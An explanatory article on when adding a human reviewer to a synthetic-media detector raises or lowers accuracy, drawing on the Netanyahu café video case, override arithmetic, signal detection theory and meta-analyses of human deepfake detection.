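# When adding a human reviewer makes detection of synthetic media worse

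## How human review is added to a detector and how its effect is measured

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that AI has made or altered, and a deepfake is synthetic media that convincingly depicts a person. A detector is software that estimates whether an item is synthetic. Detectors miss some fakes and flag some genuine material, so organisations that use them often have a person make the final decision, expecting that person to catch the detector's mistakes. In experiments, the reviewer has sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it below what the detector achieves alone.

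A case from the 2026 Iran war shows why it can be hard to tell which has happened. On March 15 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a coffee shop to answer rumours that he was dead. Social media users ran the clip through Hive's detector, which put the probability that it was AI-generated at 96.9%. Some of them then presented the score as proof of his death, according to Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*. Other tools gave the opposite result, as Chopra (2026) reported in *What's real anymore?*. The video was genuine, which journalists established from evidence outside the file. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, matched beams and shelves in the clip to footage of the same café from September 2025, and noted that the café had posted its own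 pictures of the visit. Blachez and colleagues suspect that a light edit to blur the background caused the high score.

People overruled the detector and were right, but one success is weak evidence that human review helps in general. Someone who dismissed every flag would also have got this video right, but would let every deepfake through. Measuring whether a reviewer (a person who judges an item alongside or after a detector) helps requires many items, the true origin of each, and a count of correct and incorrect overrides. In everyday cases, the true origin is seldom known. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, the evidence that the images were real was the word of the people who had posted them. Experimenters avoid this problem by assembling the test items themselves.

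### Ways of adding a person

In final-say review, the reviewer sees the detector's verdict and then decides. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls this the AI-first workflow, and it is close to what most people mean by "human in the loop". *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathered 106 experiments from many fields. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving input from the AI.

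In a human-first workflow, the reviewer records a provisional judgment before seeing the machine's advice and may then revise it. In one deepfake experiment, participants watched a video and set a slider somewhere between full confidence that it was a deepfake and full confidence that it was not. They then saw a model's probability estimate and could move the slider again. Recording a first judgment takes extra time, but it lets a researcher see whose judgment the advice changed and in which direction.

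In independent combination, the human and the machine each judge without seeing the other's answer, and a fixed rule merges the two answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, study one such rule, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. If the human and the AI agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second human breaks the tie. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) mentions another possible rule, which is to take whichever answer was given with more confidence.

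Routing sends only some items to a person, usually those on which the machine has low confidence. Designers still have to choose whether the person sees the machine's answer. Routing also makes it harder to compare the person with the machine, because the person gets the hard items. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI model was right on only 46 of the 122 low-confidence items. A reviewer's accuracy on those items should be compared with the model's accuracy on the same 122, because its accuracy on all items would be far too high a standard.

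### Human alone, AI alone, and the two together

Suppose a test contains 200 videos, half of them synthetic. The detector alone judges 180 correctly, or 90%. People alone judge 140 correctly, or 70%. In final-say review, similar people see the detector's verdicts and give the final answers, of which 164 are correct, or 82%.

In this test, people were 12 percentage points more accurate with AI assistance than without it, but 8 points less accurate than the detector alone. A report could truthfully give only the 12-point gain, but without the detector's own score, readers couldn't tell that adding human review had lowered accuracy.

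Vaccaro and colleagues use "augmentation" for a combination that does better than the human alone, as 82% does against the human's 70%. They use "synergy" for one that does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. The 82% is not synergy because the AI alone scored 90%, but it would have been synergy if more discerning reviewers had brought the total to 188 correct answers, or 94%. Synergy is also often called "complementarity". People can also do worse with assistance than without it, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls impairment.

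In experiments, people advised by an AI can be less accurate than the AI alone, or more accurate than either the AI or people alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone reached 73%. When the same experimenters used the same interface to classify images of birds, again with an AI that was 73% accurate, people scored 81% alone and 90% with advice.

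There is sometimes a good reason to leave out the AI-alone figure. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the practical choice is between a person with the tool and a person without it, so augmentation is the right test. But a study without the AI-alone figure cannot show synergy, however large the gain it reports.

### Scoring the judgments

Accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, hides which mistakes a judge makes. The audit by Blachez and colleagues, who work for the misinformation monitor NewsGuard, offers numbers to work with. They gave a detector called ScamAI 15 authentic war photographs and 15 versions of them that an AI tool had altered heavily, and they counted any score of 50% or more as a verdict of "AI-generated". ScamAI flagged 12 of the 15 altered images, a detection rate of 80%. It also flagged 6 of the 15 authentic ones, a false-alarm rate of 40%.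 Accuracy over the 30 images was 70%. (With so few images, a single one shifts either rate by nearly 7 points, so these figures are rough.)

Prevalence is the share of items under review that are synthetic. The auditors set it at 50% for those 30 images. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, but in a queue of 1,000 images where prevalence is 2%, the detector would catch 16 of the 20 synthetic images and flag 392 of the 980 genuine ones. Its accuracy would fall to about 60%, and only about 4% of its flags would be correct. A program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. Accuracy from a balanced test therefore does not carry over to a queue with a different mix.

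Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, splits performance into two parts. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well a judge separates the two classes, apart from any leaning towards one answer. Response bias, written c, is the leaning. In the usual version,

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

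where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes roughly 1. A judge who guesses has a d′ of 0. ScamAI's rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about −0.3, the minus sign marking a readiness to answer "synthetic". Now take an invented judge who catches only 60% of synthetic images but raises false alarms on only 20% of genuine ones. This judge has the same d′, 1.1, and a c of +0.3. On a balanced test both score 70%. In the queue with 2% prevalence the reluctant judge scores about 80% and ScamAI about 60%, though neither is better at telling real from fake.

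Calibration is the match between how confident a judge is and how often the judge is right. If a detector is well calibrated, about 31 of every 1,000 videos it scores as 96.9% likely to be fake will be genuine. Netanyahu's video could have been one of those 31. The episode shows the problem with reading 96.9% as certainty, but it does not by itself show that Hive's score was badly calibrated.

None of these measures accounts for how much harm a mistake does. Accuracy counts a missed deepfake and a false accusation against an honest photographer as one error each. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that including people may be worthwhile even when the AI is more accurate on average, if they reduce rare errors with very bad consequences.

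### Overreliance and harmful overrides

A reviewer with the final say must judge both the item and the detector's verdict on it. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence, as when a reviewer reads the 96.9% and never looks for other footage of the café. Overreliance is accepting machine advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting machine advice that is right. Automation bias can lead to overreliance, but a reviewer may also accept a wrong verdict after searching hard and finding nothing amiss with a good fake.

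Some researchers define overreliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when a person's first judgment was correct, the advice was wrong, and the person switched to follow it. Agreement on a wrong answer doesn't by itself show reliance, because the person and the machine may have made the same mistake independently. Only studies that record a person's judgment before showing the advice can apply this definition, so rates of overreliance from studies with different designs may not be comparable.

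Back in the invented test, the detector was right on 180 videos and wrong on 20. The 164 correct final answers could have come about like this:

| | Reviewer accepts the verdict | Reviewer rejects the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right (180) | 156 correct answers | 24 errors: harmful overrides |
| Detector wrong (20) | 12 errors: overreliance | 8 correct answers: helpful overrides |

An override is helpful if the detector's verdict was wrong and harmful if it was right. With only two possible answers, every harmful override is also a case of underreliance. In the 12 cases of overreliance, the reviewer accepted errors that the detector had already made. The 24 harmful overrides are new errors that the reviewer introduced.

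Only harmful overrides can push the combined score below the detector's own, because whenever the reviewer accepts a verdict, the final answer is the detector's. Each helpful override adds one correct answer and each harmful one removes one, so the reviewer here finishes with 180 + 8 − 24 = 164 correct answers, or 82%. A reviewer who accepted every verdict would show overreliance on all 20 of the detector's mistakes but would still score 90%. Overreliance limits what a reviewer can add, which is a real failing in someone whose job is to catch errors, but it cannot explain a score below the detector's.

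How often people override an AI is a poor guide to whether they improve its accuracy. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) work through the extremes for an AI that is right two-thirds of the time in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. If the AI is right on 8 of 12 decisions and a person overrides 4, final accuracy is 100% when those 4 are the AI's mistakes and 33.3% when the AI was right on all 4.

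In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable and gave them advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They sorted the decisions with a scheme from *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025). Among participants who saw only the AI's overall advice, 10.9% of decisions were helpful overrides and 24.2% were harmful overrides. As a result, their final accuracy was 61.8%, about 13 points below the AI's. They also accepted wrong advice in 14.1% of decisions, but this did not add to the gap because the AI was wrong in those cases too. The experiment cannot show whether the AI helped participants, since it did not measure their accuracy without advice.

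Discrimination can be measured for advice as well as for videos. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm, so d′ measures how well people tell good advice from bad. The car-price participants followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and incorrect advice 56.2% of the time, a d′ of about 0.3. Their overrides were close to random, and when three-quarters of the verdicts are correct, most random overrides reject correct verdicts.

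## What probability theory predicts when a person can overrule a detector

Berger and colleagues built a model that predicts how many helpful and harmful overrides a reviewer will make. It needs four numbers. The person's unaided accuracy is pH and the detector's is pAI. The other two describe what the person does after forming a view and finding that the detector disagrees. HR is how often the person switches to the detector's answer when the detector is right, and FAR is how often the person switches when the detector is wrong. (The letters stand for the hit rate and false-alarm rate for advice, so FAR is not the rate at which a detector flags genuine videos.)

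### The override condition

With two possible answers, the final one can be right in three ways. The person and the detector may both be right. The person may be right and hold firm against a wrong verdict. Or the person may be wrong and switch to a right verdict. The model adds up the chances:

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)·pAI·HR

Subtracting pAI, the detector's own accuracy, leaves the change that review makes:

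change = pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) − (1 − pH)·pAI·(1 − HR)

The part before the minus sign is the share of items with a helpful override, and the part after it is the share with a harmful one. Review beats the detector only if the helpful share is larger. The same condition is easier to read as odds:

pAI / (1 − pAI) < [pH / (1 − pH)] × [(1 − FAR) / (1 − HR)]

The left side is the detector's odds of being right. The right side is the person's own odds multiplied by their selectivity, which is how many times more often they resist wrong advice than right advice. Someone who resists both equally often has a selectivity of 1 and can beat only a detector less accurate than they are. Anyone less accurate than the detector needs a selectivity above 1, and the required value rises steeply as detectors improve. A person who is right 66% of the time needs a selectivity of about 2.1 to beat an 80% detector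 and about 9.8 to beat a 95% one.

The model assumes that the person and the detector make errors independently, so a video that fools the detector is no more likely than any other to fool the person. It also assumes that people never change their minds when the detector agrees with them.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a version that does not assume independence. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and any answer they agree on is kept, the combination beats both of them exactly when helpful overrides outnumber harmful ones. The proof is little more than counting, so the condition holds whatever the pattern of errors. They then counted overrides in seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. In all four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians,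 harmful overrides outnumbered helpful ones (238 to 202 for knee scans, for example), and final accuracy fell below the AI's.

Judging by the counts that Campagner and colleagues report, these failures seem to come from clinicians rejecting right advice. In those four studies, clinicians who were wrong kept their answer despite right advice 59% to 84% of the time, and a more accurate AI gives them more right advice to reject. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. But clinicians who were right kept their answer despite wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time, so they had hardly stopped correcting the AI.

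People sometimes abandon their answer after seeing that it matches the AI's. In a study of spinal X-rays, this happened in 26 of the 191 cases where the two agreed, and 16 of those changes were from right to wrong. Final accuracy was still 10 points above the AI's, because helpful overrides outnumbered harmful ones by 45 to 9. Campagner and colleagues' general theorem accounts for such cases: the net gain from overrides must exceed any net loss from abandoning shared answers.

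### How a better detector can turn a gain into a loss

Suppose the reviewer is right 66% of the time unaided, as Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, found for recruited participants judging videos. Suppose also that the reviewer adopts 34% of right opposing verdicts and 20% of wrong ones, which are the averages that Berger and colleagues measured across ten datasets. The model then gives these results:

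| Detector alone | Helpful overrides | Harmful overrides | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 18.5% of items | 14.6% of items | 68.9% |
| 80% | 10.6% of items | 18.0% of items | 72.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% of items | 21.3% of items | 76.3% |

Review breaks even when the detector is about 70% accurate. It produces synergy with the 65% detector but only augmentation with the two stronger ones, where the loss compared with using the detector alone grows from about 7 points to about 19 as the detector improves.

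Each extra percentage point of detector accuracy raises final accuracy by only about a quarter of a point, because the reviewer rejects so much correct advice. Even with a perfect detector, final accuracy would stay below 78%.

The example has limits, because people who learned how they had scored would not keep rejecting two-thirds of a perfect detector's corrections for long. The 34% and 20% are averages over tasks as different as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake hotel reviews, and they would change with the detector, what people knew about it and the kind of item. Across Campagner and colleagues' seven clinical studies, participants adopted between 16% and 81% of correct opposing advice and between 9% and 36% of wrong opposing advice. If the reviewer in the example still adopted 20% of wrong opposing verdicts but 61% of correct ones, they would match the 80% detector's accuracy.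 The 70% threshold therefore doesn't carry over to real deployments, but for any fixed habits of taking advice, there is a detector accuracy above which adding the reviewer makes the results less accurate.

### Prevalence and the cost of errors

Whether a reviewer meets the override condition depends on the mix of items. The effect is easy to calculate under two fixed rules. Under the first, an item counts as synthetic only if both the detector and the reviewer call it synthetic. An organisation follows this rule when it sends flagged items to a person and lets everything else through. Under the second, an item counts as synthetic if either one calls it synthetic, as when a person checks only the items that the detector has passed.

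In the figures from Groh and colleagues, the detector has a detection rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 24%, and the reviewer has rates of 57% and 25%. (The false-alarm figures are upper limits, because they include some fifty-fifty answers.) If the two judges' errors are independent among synthetic items and among genuine ones, their rates multiply. Both judges catch 0.84 × 0.57, or about 48%, of synthetic items, and both wrongly flag 0.24 × 0.25, or 6%, of genuine ones. Under the either-one rule, only the 7% of synthetic items that both judges miss go undetected, but 43% of genuine items are wrongly flagged.

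| | Detector alone | Both must agree | Either one suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 84% | 48% | 93% |
| False-alarm rate | 24% | 6% | 43% |
| Accuracy at 50% prevalence | 80% | 71% | 75% |
| Accuracy at 1% prevalence | 76% | 94% | 57% |
| Flagged items that are synthetic, at 50% prevalence | 78% | 89% | 68% |
| Flagged items that are synthetic, at 1% prevalence | 3.4% | 7.5% | 2.1% |

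Calling an item synthetic only when the reviewer and the detector both flag it lowers accuracy by 9 points on a balanced test, compared with the detector alone, but raises it by 17 points when only 1 item in 100 is synthetic. This rule beats the detector alone whenever prevalence is below about 33%, while calling an item synthetic when either one flags it does so only when prevalence is above about 68%. Most experiments use balanced sets, so a reviewer who lowers accuracy in the laboratory could raise it in a queue where fakes are rare, provided that people and detectors have the same error rates there.

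Accuracy ignores how much harm each mistake does, so it makes more sense to choose between the rules by comparing the harm their mistakes cause. Among 10,000 videos of which 100 are synthetic, requiring agreement spares 1,782 genuine videos from a false flag and lets 36 more deepfakes through. This reduces total harm if a missed deepfake does less than about 49 times as much harm as a false flag. A bank screening video calls for impostors might put the ratio far higher, while a platform deciding whose posts to delete might put it lower. If half the videos are synthetic, requiring agreement reduces total harm only if a false flag is at least about twice as harmful as a miss.

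### Why an ideal reviewer would not lose accuracy

Seeing a detector's verdict would never make an ideal reviewer do worse on average. The reviewer could ignore the verdict or copy it every time, so the best way of using both sources must be at least as good as either the person or the detector alone. Reviewers who do worse than the detector therefore do so because they weighted the evidence badly, not because they had extra information.

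To weight the detector's output well, however, a reviewer must know how reliable the detector and their own judgment are, how the errors of the two are correlated and how common synthetic items are. In a medical example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and raise false alarms on 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them leaves only a 6.5% chance that the patient is ill. If their errors are independent, flags from both raise it to 83.1%. Two flags can therefore justify treatment when one would not, but only if the person deciding knows that one flag is weak evidence and two are strong.

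The paper also proves that, under squared error and similar ways of scoring a judgment, the human's improvement from using the AI equals the value that the AI's information would have for an ideal user, minus a penalty for misusing it. That value is never negative, but the human does worse with the AI than alone when the penalty exceeds it.

In the example with the 80% detector, the detector is right in 67% of its disagreements with the reviewer, yet the reviewer sides with it in only 29% of them. Signal detection theory separates two faults here. The reviewer is poor at telling whether opposing advice is right, with a d′ of about 0.43, and is strongly biased towards keeping their own answer. With the same d′ and the best possible bias, the reviewer would side with the detector in about 96% of disagreements and finish less than 0.2 points above it. Correcting this bias would therefore recover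 the 7 points lost through review but add almost nothing more. For the pair to do clearly better than the detector alone, the reviewer would have to be much better at recognising when the detector is wrong.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show how to make this split in experimental data. Their baseline is the better of the human's score alone and the AI's score alone. Their upper limit is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the item and both answers and chooses between them. They also calculate a middle figure, the score of someone who sides with the AI as often as the participants did but on the best occasions. The gap between the upper limit and the middle figure is the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom, and the remaining gap down to the participants' actual score is the loss from following it on the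 wrong items. On this definition, people overrely only if they side with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. The reviewer in the example underrelies, despite accepting some wrong verdicts.

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the same group applied a related measure to the deepfake videos. It estimates how much an ideal decision-maker could learn from each set of answers, as a share of what all the available information would allow. The detector's predictions held about 65% of the possible value, and unaided people's answers held about 15%. The answers people gave after seeing the detector's predictions held about 30%, less than half the value of the predictions alone.

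### Correlated errors

A reviewer can correct the detector only on items where the detector is wrong and the reviewer is right. If the fakes that fool detectors also tend to fool people, there are fewer such items. The usual measure of this overlap is the covariance of their errors, which is how much more often both are wrong on the same item than if their errors were independent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls it "excess joint error".

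With a 66% reviewer and an 80% detector, independent errors would leave both wrong on 6.8% of items and the detector alone wrong on 13.2%. A reviewer who settled every disagreement correctly would reach 93.2%. If both were wrong on 11.8% of items instead, a covariance of 0.05, that maximum would fall to 88.2%. If the reviewer were wrong on everything the detector got wrong, the reviewer could not improve on the detector's 80%. For reviewers who settle disagreements imperfectly, covariance lowers final accuracy by the covariance times (HR − FAR). With a covariance of 0.05 and the uptake rates used above, the loss is only 0.7 points, because those reviewers were already making little use of the opportunity to correct the detector.

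Showing people the detector's answer can itself increase the correlation between their errors and the detector's. As *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* points out, assistance may raise people's accuracy on items that the AI gets right and lower it on items that the AI gets wrong, with no change overall. For example, if a detector is right on 80% of items, a reviewer who went from 66% accuracy on both kinds of item to 70% on the first and 50% on the second would still score 66% overall. But the share of items that the reviewer got right and the detector got wrong would fall from 13.2% to 10%.

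Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how good a combination could be if a statistical model merged the two judgments ideally, using how strongly each judge leaned as well as which answer each gave. For a task with two answers, their result amounts to

d′ of the pair = √[(d′H² + d′AI² − 2ρ·d′H·d′AI) / (1 − ρ²)]

where ρ is the correlation between the strength of the human's evidence and the machine's, once the true answer is taken into account. The detector in the prevalence example has a d′ of 1.70 and the reviewer 0.85. With ρ at 0, the pair reaches 1.90, which on a balanced test means about 83% accuracy against the detector's 80%. That is the most an ideal combiner could get from this reviewer, and it is only 3 points. With ρ at 0.4 the gain nearly disappears, and at 0.5 it is exactly zero. (Above 0.5 the formula rises again,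 because an ideal combiner could use one judge's errors to cancel the other's. It would take very exact knowledge of both judges to do that in practice.)

A correlation of 0.4 is plausible, since Steyvers and colleagues estimated roughly that value between people and image classifiers judging distorted photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects. Pairs of people correlated at about 0.7, as did pairs of classifiers, so combining a person with a classifier was often better than combining two judges of the same kind. They call a human–machine pair complementary only if it outperforms both a pair of humans and a pair of machines, which is a harder test than beating each judge alone. They showed that a pair can pass this test only when the human and the machine are fairly close in accuracy, and that the allowable difference shrinks as the correlation between them grows. These results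 don't cover a human with the final say, because a statistical model combined the judgments.

Later theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) examined a rule in which a second human decides when the first human and the machine disagree. When human judgments correlated strongly with the machine's and weakly with one another, the rule did not beat both the machine and a majority vote of humans at any combination of accuracies. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derived the error correlations needed for a gain from combining humans and AI, and found that current models did not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make the models err differently from people had little effect.

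A reviewer can also easily count the same evidence twice. If a smeared hairline makes the reviewer distrust a video and the detector has reacted to the same smear, their agreement is only one piece of evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models people who always make this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. In this model, the effect of the AI's advice depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Advice always helps when the overlap is below one-half, however weak the AI, but a weak AI makes the person's judgments worse when the overlap is above one-half.

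When the overlap is about two-thirds and prior knowledge is worth as much as the person's own evidence, advice does harm if the AI's evidence is less than about 0.68 times as precise as the person's. Above about 1.1 times, the AI does better alone, so synergy is possible only between those two points. With an overlap of 0.45, synergy is possible until the AI's evidence is about 1.5 times as precise. These figures do not transfer to deepfakes, because the model concerns estimates of a quantity rather than yes-or-no verdicts. The model's more general result is that, at any level of overlap, a sufficiently good AI does better without people who neglect correlation.

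### What no fixed rule can guarantee

It might seem that confidence could solve the problem: let whichever judge is surer decide. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that this cannot be relied on, even when both judges are perfectly calibrated. Here is an invented set of 100 videos on which it fails:

| Videos | Detector's probability of "synthetic" | Reviewer's probability of "synthetic" | Actually synthetic |
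|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

The detector and the reviewer are both calibrated. Of the 50 videos the detector scores at 80%, 40 are synthetic, and of the 50 it scores at 40%, 20 are. The same is true of the reviewer's scores. If each calls a video synthetic when the probability is above 50%, each is right on 70 of the 100 videos. But on the 20 videos where they disagree, the more confident one is always wrong. Following the more confident one gets 60 right, as does averaging the two probabilities, which is fewer than either gets alone.

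The theorem covers every rule that uses only the two probabilities and always returns the same answer for the same pair. Unless such a rule effectively defers to the same judge every time, it does worse than the less accurate judge on some set of items. This can happen because calibration describes each judge separately. An 80% score from the detector is accurate across all the videos that receive it, but the true rate may be quite different among those on which the reviewer disagrees.

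This result concerns what can be guaranteed, not how often combinations fail, and the set of videos above was constructed to make one fail. Peng and colleagues identify two things that can prevent such a failure: independence between the judges' errors, and a record of how both judges did on the same items. Nobody can simply assume that a person's errors are independent of a detector's. Anyone with a record for these 100 videos would see that "genuine" was the right answer in every disagreement, and could classify 80 correctly. But an ordinary reviewer, who sees a percentage on a screen, seldom has such a record.

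The theorem also leaves one exception. Deferring to a calibrated judge is always safe if that judge is completely certain, because nothing the other judge says could change the answer, but being 95% sure is not enough. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one party decide by default and having the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes. The journalists who checked Netanyahu's coffee-shop video against earlier footage were close to certain, but a reviewer whose only evidence is that a face looks wrong lacks that certainty, however strong the impression.

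## Tests of people judging images, video and voices without help

Whether a reviewer can improve on a detector depends partly on how accurate the reviewer is alone. The worked examples so far use a reviewer accuracy of 66%, which comes from a single experiment. The average across larger collections of studies is lower.

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. They searched in June and October 2024 for original research on how well people detect high-quality deepfakes, and they found an average accuracy of 55.5%. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, gives these results by medium:

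| Medium | Average accuracy | Confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |

(The overall average also takes in 15 results for text, at 52.0%.)

Every confidence interval includes 50%, and Diel and colleagues conclude that people perform at chance. The data don't support so strong a conclusion. The interval for voices, based on only eight results, runs from 38% to 83%, so listeners could be guessing or could be good at detecting synthetic voices.

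Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, reached the opposite conclusion from nearly the same average. Across 36 studies of still faces, with 13,197 participants, they found accuracy of 56.1%, which was above chance. The disagreement matters little for human review. Under the override condition, someone who is right 56% of the time must resist wrong advice about 3.1 times as often as right advice to beat a detector that is 80% accurate, compared with 2.1 times for someone who is right 66% of the time.

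People judge fakes less accurately than genuine items, but the size of the gap is less clear. Diel and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.64 and interpret it as a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake. They appear to have divided 0.64 by 1.64, which converts odds to a probability but does not work for a ratio of two odds. If 0.64 compares the odds of being right on fakes with those on genuine items, an overall accuracy of 55.5% would mean roughly 50% on fakes and 61% on genuine items. Stockner and colleagues also found higher accuracy on real faces than on synthetic ones.

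Both meta-analyses found better results in experiments that tried to improve detection, with 65.1% for Diel and colleagues and 62.2% for Stockner and colleagues. The 65.1% combines feedback training with AI support and with software that exaggerates a fake's distortions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies published up to December 2023 and found mixed results from such interventions. They also found that accuracy varied widely, and that people did better than AI models in some studies and worse in others.

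### Students and detectors on the same faces and videos

Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, tested people and detectors on the same items, first still faces and then videos.

In the first experiment, 2,203 undergraduates each rated 200 faces on a scale from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). Half the faces were photographs from Flickr and half came from StyleGAN2, an image generator made by NVIDIA. The researchers had discarded generated faces with visible flaws. Students called 67% of the real faces and 69% of the generated ones real. Their accuracy was 49%, and their d′ was about −0.1, which means they could not tell the two apart. A detector built on ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, was right on 97% of both the real and the generated faces. A second detector, which analyses the frequency patterns in an image, reached 79%.

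In the second experiment, 1,901 undergraduates watched 70 ten-second clips of strangers talking. Half of the clips had manipulated faces. They came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public collection of more than 100,000 videos. About half of the students heard the sound, and the rest watched muted versions. The students classified 63% of the clips correctly, including 75% of the genuine clips and 50% of the fakes. Two detectors were less accurate. FaceForensics, which uses a network called Xception, was correct 49% of the time, and a recurrent neural network that processes whole frames was correct 39% of the time.

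FaceForensics labelled most clips fake, including 83% of the fakes and 86% of the genuine clips. The students caught fewer fakes but were better at telling fakes from genuine clips, with a d′ of about 0.7, compared with about −0.1 for the detector.

In the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*, the co-author Brian Cahill attributes the students' advantage to the richer cues in video. That may be part of the reason, but the choice of detectors also matters. Neither video detector had trained on clips from this collection. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues left out detectors that had, such as GenConViT, to test how existing tools handle unfamiliar material. A detector developed for this collection was right about 80% of the time in the experiment by Groh and colleagues, well above the students' 63%.

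In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people clips from FakeAVCeleb, a collection in which the sound, the picture or both may be fake. Participants averaged 63.3% at the first attempt, while detectors in earlier research had scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on the same clips. So the Florida experiment shows that people can beat a detector on videos it handles poorly, but not that they are generally better at judging video. Its results for faces and videos are also hard to compare, because the researchers removed flawed fakes from the faces but did not screen the videos in the same way.

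On the videos, a student's chance of rating a randomly chosen genuine clip as more real than a randomly chosen fake ranged from 35% to 98%, with an average of 67%. Students who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking, reported a less positive mood or were more practised with technology did slightly better. But all the measured traits, together with age, gender and whether the clip had sound, explained only about 10% of the variation between students. With still faces, they explained almost none. An employer could not use such a questionnaire to pick out good reviewers.

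### Voices

In the best-known listening test, which is now old, Mai, Bray and colleagues (*Warning*, 2023) recruited 529 people to judge short clips in English or Mandarin. Each language had one female speaker, and the fakes came from VITS, a publicly available text-to-speech model. Listeners who heard one clip at a time judged 70% correctly. They caught 73% of the fakes and called 32% of the genuine clips fake. Replaying a clip did not help, and neither language was easier.

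A detector trained on the same speakers and the same generator separated real from fake perfectly. Detectors trained on other recordings rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine clip only 25% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Listeners scored about 74% on the same measure. A human reviewer would therefore have helped correct the detectors trained on other recordings, but would have risked adding errors to the results of the perfect one.

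Newer clones seem harder to detect. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, summarise tests by Barrington and colleagues (2025), who used a commercial cloning system. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right only about 60% of the time. The two teams used different speakers, clips and questions, so the fall from 70% to 60% is not a measured trend. For fraud, the 80% figure is probably more worrying, because an employee who takes a call that seems to be from the boss is listening for who is speaking and may never consider whether the voice is synthetic.

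Evidence is mixed on whether the same voices fool both people and detectors. If they do, a reviewer could correct fewer of a detector's mistakes. Sun and colleagues describe a game-based study by Müller and colleagues (2022) in which people and detectors tended to fail on similar types of fake. Sun and colleagues also describe work by Warren and colleagues (2024) in which people recognised genuine voices more often than several detectors did, and caught some robotic-sounding fakes that the detectors missed.

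### The lean towards "real"

Most people who judge images and videos lean towards calling them real. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, found this lean in 195 people aged 21 to 40, who each judged four clips of public figures. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, also found it when they had paid online workers make 960 judgments of 96 videos, half from the AV-Deepfake1M collection and half from the Trusted Media Challenge. The table gives d′ and response bias (c), calculated from each study's average rates. A positive c means a lean towards "real".

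| Study and material | Fakes caught | Genuine items called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, faces | 31% | 33% | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, videos | 50% | 25% | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Hashmi and colleagues, FakeAVCeleb, first attempt | 51% | 24% | 0.7 | +0.3 |
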